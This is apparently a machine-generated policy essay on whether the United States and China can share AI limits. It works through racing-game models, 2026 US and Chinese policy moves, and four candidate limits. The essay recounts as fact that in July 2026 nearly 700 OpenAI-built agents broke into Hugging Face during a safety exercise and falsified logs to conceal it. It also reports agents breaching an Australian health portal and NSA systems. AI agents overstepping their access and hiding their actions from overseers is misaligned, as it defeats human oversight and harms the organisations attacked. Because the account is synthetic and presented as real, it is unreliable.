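A two-state example with invented numbers can drop that last assumption. If both states keep to a common AI limit, each gets 60 from AI that arrives slowly and safely. If only one races, it wins a prize of 100 and the other gets 20. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 60 on average. If either state races, there is also a probability *p* of a disaster in which both states lose 100 and neither gets the prize.

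If its rival keeps to the limit, a state gets 60 by doing the same. Racing alone is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 100 − 200*p*. Keeping to the limit is therefore the best reply when *p* is at least 20 percent, since 100 − 200*p* is then no more than 60.

More generally, call the prize *V*, the value of shared restraint *S* and the loss in a disaster *D*. Racing alone is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD*, so restraint is the best reply to restraint when

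*p* ≥ (*V* − *S*) / (*V* + *D*).

A worse disaster lowers this threshold. If *D* were 900 instead of 100, the threshold would be 4 percent. The table uses the original numbers and shows one state's average result above and below the 20 percent threshold.

| | Disaster probability 10% | Disaster probability 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the limit | 60 | 60 |
| It races and the rival does not | 80 | 40 |
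| Both race | 44 | 12 |
| The rival races and it does not | 8 | −16 |

At 10 percent this is a prisoner's dilemma, since each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. At 30 percent, each state does best by keeping to the limit if its rival does and racing if its rival races, so restraint depends on trust. If a state thinks its rival will keep to the limit with probability *t*, it expects a payoff of 76*t* − 16 from keeping to the limit and 28*t* + 12 from racing. It should therefore keep to the limit only if *t* is above about 58 percent.

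The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If Washington puts the probability of disaster at 30 percent and Beijing puts it at 10 percent, Beijing races whatever Washington does. If Washington understands this, it races too, because its payoff is 12 if it races and −16 if it holds back. Convincing only one government that AI is dangerous is therefore not enough to prevent a race.

Concern for relative gains raises the threshold further. If each state subtracts half of the other's result from its own, restraint is the best reply to restraint only when *p* is above about 43 percent. If each subtracts the other's full result, no probability short of certainty is enough, because a disaster that hurts both equally leaves neither behind the other. Few governments would see their own destruction that way, so concern for relative gains probably fades as the possible disaster gets worse,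 which limits this argument.

### What newer models add

At the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) studied a similar game in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each can develop it at a baseline pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. Building it first is worth *A* and building it second is worth *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below one half, of building it first.

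Restraint is the best reply to restraint when the shared cost, *c*, exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). Suppose *A* is 100 and *B* is 20. If *x* is 25 percent, *c* must exceed 20. If accelerating barely helps, so that *x* is 45 percent, *c* need only exceed 4. The incentive to race therefore depends on how much speed a country gains by neglecting safety, as well as on the value of the prize.

Abraham and colleagues also model the countries investing in AI year after year without knowing when AGI will arrive. Suppose accelerating brings a net gain of 10 if AGI arrives this year but loses 2 in ordinary commercial returns if it does not. Restraint is then the better choice only while the chance of arrival this year is below one in six. This weakens the hope that governments will agree on limits once the danger is close, because the temptation to race grows as AGI becomes more likely to arrive.

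Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* They model two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with low technical uncertainty, their formulas make pausing the best response to a pause if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If the rival is racing, the threshold rises to 8.9 times.

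A large lead affects the two states differently. If the front-runner would win nine times out of ten when both behave alike, it will pause if its rival does, even if losing control would do it no harm beyond the lost prize. The laggard will pause only if that further harm is at least 3.7 in the model's units, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. A big American lead might therefore make Washington more willing to accept limits and Beijing less so. This preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Its formulas are easy to check, but the 15 percent risk is a judgment based on surveys of experts.

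Two models by Fudenberg and Koh concern companies, though both papers suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the first, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a developer can stop but never restart. If each developer sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because each knows that stopping will persuade its rival to stop too. If they detect each other's stops slowly enough, they may race until disaster is certain. They may also do so if each thinks its rival is likely to be a fanatic who will never stop. Faster detection doesn't always help, since when trust is moderate it can tempt each side to wait for the other to stop first.

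In the September model, developers can pause and resume while safety research advances steadily. Among the equilibria studied, racing is the only one when the risk is low, pacing is the only one when it is high, and both are possible in between. A leader that paces itself moves a chosen distance ahead of what is safe, then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a developer can build up a larger lead before anyone reacts.

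This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing more about rivals made a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model could not respond to what they learned. Knowing that a rival is close encourages a developer to hurry, while seeing that the rival has stopped gives it a reason to stop too. For the United States and China, knowing whether the other is keeping to a limit is probably more useful than knowing who is ahead.

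These models show that defection is not inevitable, and that rivals who both see the danger may still race. They cannot be used to estimate the actual chance of disaster.

### American promises without a federal rule

In October 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). States including California, New York, Colorado and Texas had passed their own laws, and President Trump had issued orders intended to limit what states could do.

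Trump's position moved back and forth. On June 2 he signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, described this as a major change of policy, although developers could refuse.

By September 14 Trump was attacking the idea of new limits on AI. He wrote that the only guardrail it needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and called efforts to restrict the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy", Boak (2026) reports in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*. In the same post he took credit for having stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. On a call with Nvidia's chief executive that day, he said that the United States had to beat China and dismissed fears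 of AI taking over as a "hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

Two weeks later Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the document is a single page. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities and unauthorized hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Outside auditors would examine these controls, and a committee of independent directors would make sure the company fixed any problems.

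These are sensible precautions, but a company that ignores them breaks no law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). An order he signed the same day directed federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" and imposed no duties on private companies. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) suggests that the promises could still influence what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

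In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The group first met at the end of the month to discuss how existing liability laws might apply. Baker Botts adds that Trump and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, both promised to enforce existing laws strictly. Ferguson, who is investigating several AI companies, also warned that large developers might use safety rules to keep out competitors.

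The midterm elections in November made a federal law more likely. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both houses of Congress, and that one of the party's representatives was rewriting a bill that would require more reporting of safety incidents, as well as audits when AI systems help build new models. But as of December 1 the bill was still only a proposal, and Trump could veto it.

The accord gives foreign governments little to copy. They could ask their own developers for similar promises, but Washington would have trouble excluding a Chinese company from the American market for breaking a rule that American companies are free to break. Beijing can also reasonably ask whether American developers would abandon any restraint after their next commercial setback.

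### Chinese controls at home and suspicion abroad

China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does. Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*, a Bulgarian report that draws partly on Bloomberg, says that Beijing has built AI oversight into its cybersecurity law and applies strict rules to public content and system safety. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has warned that misuse of AI could endanger political security and critical infrastructure. Mint reports that in September the country's internet regulator updated its AI safety framework, which warns of more sophisticated cyberattacks and a possible loss of control over the technology.

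These rules show that the Chinese government is willing and able to restrain its own companies. They are weaker evidence that it would accept a limit on how capable its AI systems become. Many of its controls protect the government's hold on information, and it would want those controls regardless of what other countries did. Vesti.bg describes Beijing as treating domestic security and international competition as separate matters.

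Beijing rejected a slowdown two days after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed one on September 12. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance and called for open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, went further and accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly.

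The accusation was hostile but had some basis. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* points out that Amodei had also argued that the United States should keep its lead and tighten controls on exports of advanced technology to China. From Beijing's side, China would be slowing down while remaining behind and losing access to chips. Even a government that feared AI as much as Amodei does might refuse such terms because the United States would gain more from them.

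China would rather discuss common rules at the United Nations, and its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supported creating an international AI body within the UN framework. China benefits there because developing countries that want access to the technology have a large majority in the General Assembly, while an American-led forum like Altman's might exclude China. The United States has the opposite incentive. In Drezner's terms, each power prefers the forum where it has more friends, so the result may be statements of principle and no limits that bind either of them.

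### A disaster that would not stop at the border

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the military case for racing to build superintelligence rests on an assumption that also gives states reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, a state about to lose the race has a strong reason to start a war before its rival succeeds. A system that powerful would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it. The paper concludes that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to do the same.

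This is a good reply to anyone who expects superintelligence to decide the contest between the two powers. It is less effective against officials who expect AI to bring many smaller military and economic advantages with a low risk of catastrophe, and who may want to stay ahead for that reason. Trump's "hoax" remark suggests he dismisses the danger that would make restraint worthwhile.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in an essay for Persuasion that both powers should fear superintelligence because humans would not control it as they do a weapon. He also quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Anthropic's Mythos broke into almost all of its classified systems within hours. If that account is right, it supports both sides of the argument, because a government would be alarmed by such a system and would also want one before its enemies had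 it.

Events in 2026 made it harder to believe that only a rival's AI would be dangerous. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, and falsified logs to hide the break-in. Australia, an American ally, later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Amodei cited the July attack when he called for a slowdown, and warned that in six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

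In the two-state example, incidents like these should raise a government's estimate of *p*. They also show that a developer's own country may suffer first, which weakens the idea that a state can race and leave others to bear the risk. But the damage was far smaller than the catastrophes in the racing models, and officials can treat the incidents as a cybersecurity problem that better controls will solve. The United States responded with a voluntary accord, an investigation, and an agreement to set up a channel with China for reporting incidents. These measures go beyond what Washington had done before the summer, but they do not limit what either country may build.

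Developers have been more willing to slow down. In January 2026 Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. In September Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call to pace development. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked for the government's help with international coordination.

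This is an important difference from the Basel negotiations, in which the American Bankers Association opposed risk-based capital rules. A government that wants to limit AI would meet less resistance from at least some of the companies it regulates, which would make limits politically easier to impose. Ferguson may be partly right about their motives, but a company can want protection from competitors and still be right about the danger.

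The companies' support is also conditional. Each would prefer to slow down if its rivals did too, as states do in the example when the probability of disaster is 30 percent. American developers might manage to slow down together, since they can watch one another fairly closely and their government could enforce a common rule. But Chinese companies have generally not joined the calls, and no higher authority could enforce a rule on both governments. If Chinese developers kept going, Washington would face growing pressure to release its own companies from the limit as the American lead shrank.

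## Which AI limits the leading powers have reason to share

The pressure on a government to drop an AI limit depends on what the limit covers. A developer that warns a foreign government about an escaped AI agent loses very little ground to its rivals, while one that stops training for six months may lose its lead. So the United States and China could have good reasons to share one limit and defect from another.

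Simmons sorted financial rules by asking whether other countries' refusal to copy a rule harms the dominant market and whether those countries gain by copying it. Both questions also apply to AI limits, as does a third, whether each power can tell when the other is breaking the rule, because a government can't respond to a breach it doesn't notice.

The table applies these questions to four possible limits. Nobody has measured the incentives, so the entries are inferences from three premises. The first is that neither government wants to weaken its position in AI. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that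 development comes first and that fears should not lead to limits that hold it back, according to the Siberian news agency SIA. The second premise is that accidents and misuse cross borders, as when an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal. The third is that neither power can easily punish the other by closing its market, since Chinese developers have a large home market and OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell there.

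| AI limit | Harm to one power if the other refuses | What a country gains by refusing | Can others see a breach? | Closest financial case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning each other of serious incidents | Moderate, occasionally severe | Secrecy about its failures and capabilities | Often, if the incident crosses the border | Sharing evidence about securities fraud |
| Testing models before release for cyber and biological misuse | Large | A head start of a few weeks | Yes for released models, hardly for internal ones | The 1988 Basel Accord |
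| Keeping dangerous systems from non-state groups | Large | Foreign users for its open models | Yes for published models, hardly for stolen ones | Money laundering |
| Capping training or the pace of automated AI research | Possibly the largest | Military and economic advantage | Partly for large training runs, hardly for automated research | The final Basel III package |

### Warning each other of serious incidents

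If an AI agent escapes in one country and attacks a hospital in the other, a few hours' notice could help the hospital contain the damage. A warning would also let the first country's government explain that the attack was an accident, which matters between nuclear powers.

The two governments would have to agree on what counts as serious. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would require a call under Triolo's trigger if the target were in the other country, but it might not under Chan's.

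The closest financial parallel to reporting AI incidents is the memoranda on sharing evidence, which worked because each securities regulator expected to need help later. But a government that reports an AI incident admits a failure by its own developer and may reveal what that developer's systems can do, whereas a regulator that hands over trading records usually exposes someone else's fraud. Regulators also request evidence from one another routinely, while serious AI incidents may be rare, so governments would have fewer chances to reciprocate.

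Suppose, for example, that a warning benefits the recipient by 50 and harms the sender by 10 through embarrassment and lost secrets, and that each country has one serious incident a year. The channel is then worth 40 a year to each country. If each values every year's benefit at 80 percent of the previous year's, the channel's future is worth 160. A country that keeps quiet once avoids that harm of 10, but the other will close the channel if it finds out. Reporting is therefore the better choice if the chance of discovery is above about 6 percent.

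With only one incident every five years, the channel's future is worth 32, and the chance of discovery must exceed 31 percent for a country to do better by reporting. If each report also gave away enough secrets to raise the sender's loss to 25, that future would be worth only 20, and a country would do better to keep quiet even if discovery were certain. Triolo similarly thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A country would be more willing to send a report that describes the attack and how to stop it without explaining how the model works.

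Triolo adds that each government first needs a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents, because it can't share information about incidents it doesn't know about. The channel would also need technical staff to run it.

### Testing models before release

A government has its own reason to test AI models for dangerous abilities, because a model that can help someone break into a power grid or make a pathogen threatens the country that built it as well as its rivals. Testing also slows developers only modestly. A 30-day test delays every release by a month, but developers can work on the next model in the meantime, so the delay does not grow from year to year.

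Some on the Chinese side of the debate are interested in this. In an essay for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposes that Washington and Beijing next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals, and wants regulators to concentrate on making AI reliable. Gao's concern is loss of control rather than misuse, but addressing either would require someone to examine a model before its public release.

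The 1988 Basel Accord is a fair comparison because it set a minimum that many countries had some reason to want, and because a country could adopt it without enforcing it. A government could likewise adopt AI limits, write an easy test, and report that every model had passed. But foreign experts can check a released model more easily than a foreign bank's loans, because they can buy access to the model, or download it if it is open, and test it themselves.

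The comparison with banking is weaker on market incentives. Banks have some reason to care about one another's capital, but a company that uses a cheap model to answer customers' emails loses nothing if the same model helps a stranger make a pathogen. Commercial buyers may pay more for a model that resists hackers, but they have little reason to reward careful testing for biological risks, so governments would have to require it.

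Some tests are also too sensitive to share. A good cyber test may depend on software flaws that few people know about, and a good biological test may contain dangerous instructions. The two governments could still agree on which abilities to measure and how much help from a model is too much, and each keep its own test questions secret.

### Keeping dangerous systems from non-state groups

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said future US-China talks could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Neither government wants a terrorist group to have these capabilities, but their incentives depend on how the group might get them.

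Each government already has good reason to stop groups from stealing its country's AI models, whatever the other does, because a thief might sell a model to a rival. The two governments may not help each other much, though. Washington would like Chinese laboratories to be secure against criminals but not against American spies, and Beijing presumably feels the same way about American laboratories.

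A group could also download an open model, but a rule against publishing the most dangerous models would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones. China's best-known developers publish many of their models, which has won them many users abroad, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to theirs.

This resembles money laundering in that a single holdout can undermine the other countries' controls, since one published copy is enough. Suppose each country able to build such a model has an independent 5 percent chance each year of letting a copy get out. The chance that no copy gets out in a given year is then about 90 percent with two such countries and about 60 percent with ten. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore be most useful while few other countries can build these models.

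FATF's list would not transfer well to AI, because nobody could isolate China the way banks isolate a small listed country without greatly harming themselves. Listing also relies on a country fixing its laws later, and by then a developer there may have published a model that nobody can recall.

An offshore centre may suffer little from the crimes it helps to finance, but China would be exposed to attacks using its own models. Beijing therefore has a reason to restrict the most dangerous models even without American pressure.

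### Capping training or automated research

The fourth limit would restrict how capable AI systems become, either by capping the computing power used in training or by slowing the use of AI in AI research. A country that adopted such a limit alone would lose more progress the longer it kept it. If a cap slowed American progress by 20 percent while China continued at full speed, the United States would lose nearly five months of progress in two years. The 30-day test would set it back one month over the same period.

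A large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, so satellite images and sales records give outsiders some idea of where one could take place. Automated research is much harder to detect, because a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is answering customers' questions or running experiments for the next model, and it can switch between the two from one day to the next. Inspectors would need access to the developers' records, which neither government is likely to grant to its main rival at present.

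The closest financial case is the final Basel III package, which regulators delayed because they feared foreign competition. But a country that falls behind in AI may find it harder to catch up than one that loses banking business, especially if its rival's systems are improving themselves.

The higher stakes could also favour cooperation, as the racing models show. If both governments became convinced that a runaway AI system could cause a catastrophe, they would have a stronger reason to accept a cap than bank regulators ever had for accepting higher capital requirements. Gao's and Trump's remarks do not suggest that either government is close to that view.

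The premises therefore imply that the two powers should agree first on incident warnings and then on testing methods. They might make limited deals on non-state groups but should avoid a cap.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials defended the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. This gives Washington a reason to attend even if it expects no agreement.

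Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first dialogue took place in September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations. Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls this the Super Intelligence Dialogue. According to Mint, Beijing said it respected the American wording but kept writing "AI".

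Because AI is part of the trade talks, Bessent and He can offer concessions on tariffs, chips or minerals in return for a promise on AI. The specialized regulators in the Basel Committee and IOSCO can't make such trades. But a trade dispute can also interrupt the work on AI. Just before the leaders met again in November, Washington tightened its chip restrictions and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

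In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and said they had agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He also warned that the two countries' interests would not always align and that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. Nothing he listed would limit how capable either country's systems become.

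Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told NBC afterwards that they agreed on the value of at least minimal safeguards. When asked what those would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. In Shenzhen, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

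The wider APEC summit added little. Observers had expected China to use its year as host to promote AI regulation, but the leaders only commended APEC's efforts to advance discussion of AI, according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026). They also encouraged members to address the deliberate misuse of emerging technologies, according to TASS's *APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime*, but APEC cannot bind its members. Washington and Beijing scheduled the next round of their own dialogue for November 27.

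These events follow the predicted order fairly well. The governments agreed on an incident channel, planned to discuss testing, mentioned non-state groups as a possible subject and avoided the subject of a cap. But this only weakly supports the sorting, because almost all negotiators start with the easiest subject. The governments also haven't shown that the channel will work when one of them has something embarrassing to report.

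Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. This looks like an exception, because by the same three questions it should be one of the hardest limits to share. An army that lets machines decide may act faster than its enemy, and outsiders can't see whether an officer considered a strike or just approved the machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to speed up its decisions with AI to gain this kind of advantage.

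The agreement was probably possible because it demanded so little, and for now it is close to what Drezner calls a sham standard. It did not appear in any written statement from the talks. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account called for keeping AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

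In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the new understanding at least extends that principle to more kinds of operation. It could become more substantial if it defined in writing which operations it covers and what the human has to do, since each military would then have something specific to accept or refuse.

### The network of AI safety institutes

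Bessent and He negotiate about AI, while government scientists test it. Many of these scientists are in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, although it launched a counterpart to these institutes in 2025.

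The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. For that meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, false statements and different languages, largely to practice testing together. In early 2025, Singapore and Japan led a second exercise, which covered ten languages and more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The testers found that the strength of a model's safeguards varied between languages, and so did the reliability of using another AI model to grade the answers.

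The third exercise, later in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The institutes focused on how to run such tests rather than on ranking the models, because methods for testing agents were still new.

By then American interest had changed. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it, among other things, to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The United States stayed in the network but did not take part in the third exercise. Britain became the coordinator when the network changed its name.

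The tests continued without much American help, which supports the network explanation. The institutes had professional reasons to work together, and even small ones gained access to methods they could not easily have developed alone. But the network dropped "safety" from its name after the United States and Britain had removed it from their institutes' names, which suggests that the members cared about keeping the largest ones involved.

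Its results so far are shared methods, which are easy to agree on because nobody loses business by adopting them. Persuasion could explain common AI limits only if a member imposed a costly duty on its developers because of what its scientists had learned from foreign colleagues, and the joint exercises provide no example of this.

The network may still influence a rule's content, as the Basel Committee's early work on risk weights did. The institutes could develop and test methods before a large market decides to require them. It is less clear whether this would help with China, because Bessent's planned exchange on testing would take place between the US and Chinese governments, outside the network.

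### Observations that would favour each view

Suppose Congress made safety tests compulsory for every model sold in the United States, as Hassabis eventually wants. The strongest evidence for the dominant-market explanation would be if Chinese developers then submitted their models to keep American customers, and Beijing later imposed a similar test on all Chinese developers. Market access would be a very plausible cause, especially if the companies most dependent on foreign sales moved first. If Chinese developers instead gave up the American market, and Congress weakened the rule a year later because they were catching up, the sceptics would have the better explanation.

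Offering China better chips in return for a testing rule would be another useful experiment. In November, Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they could get under licence, as the country tries to build its own, though he thought China was probably many years behind. Beijing's response to a credible offer tied to a serious rule would suggest how effective access to technology is as leverage.

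China might also adopt a rule that nobody had pressed it to adopt. Another rule on political speech would be weak evidence of its interest in shared limits, but a ban on publishing models that fail a biological test would be much stronger evidence because Chinese companies would lose foreign users. If the ban followed an accident in China, self-interest would be enough to explain it. If Chinese scientists had brought the test home from work with foreign colleagues, and officials had opposed the rule until then, persuasion would explain much of the change.

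The dates on which members of the network of institutes pass laws would help separate the effect of persuasion from that of the leader's demand. If several members required the jointly developed tests by law before the United States did, particularly members that sell little to the American market, that would be evidence of persuasion. If they all waited for Washington and then acted within a year or two, the leader's demand would explain more.

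Use of the incident channel will be evidence that a government wants to keep the arrangement going only if reporting puts that government at a disadvantage, as when it discloses a failure its rival could not have discovered. If investigators found that one side had hidden a serious incident while the channel was open, that would count against even the easiest of the four limits.

A cap on training with inspections would be the strongest evidence against the prediction that countries will defect, if both countries kept to it while one of them believed it could win by breaking it.
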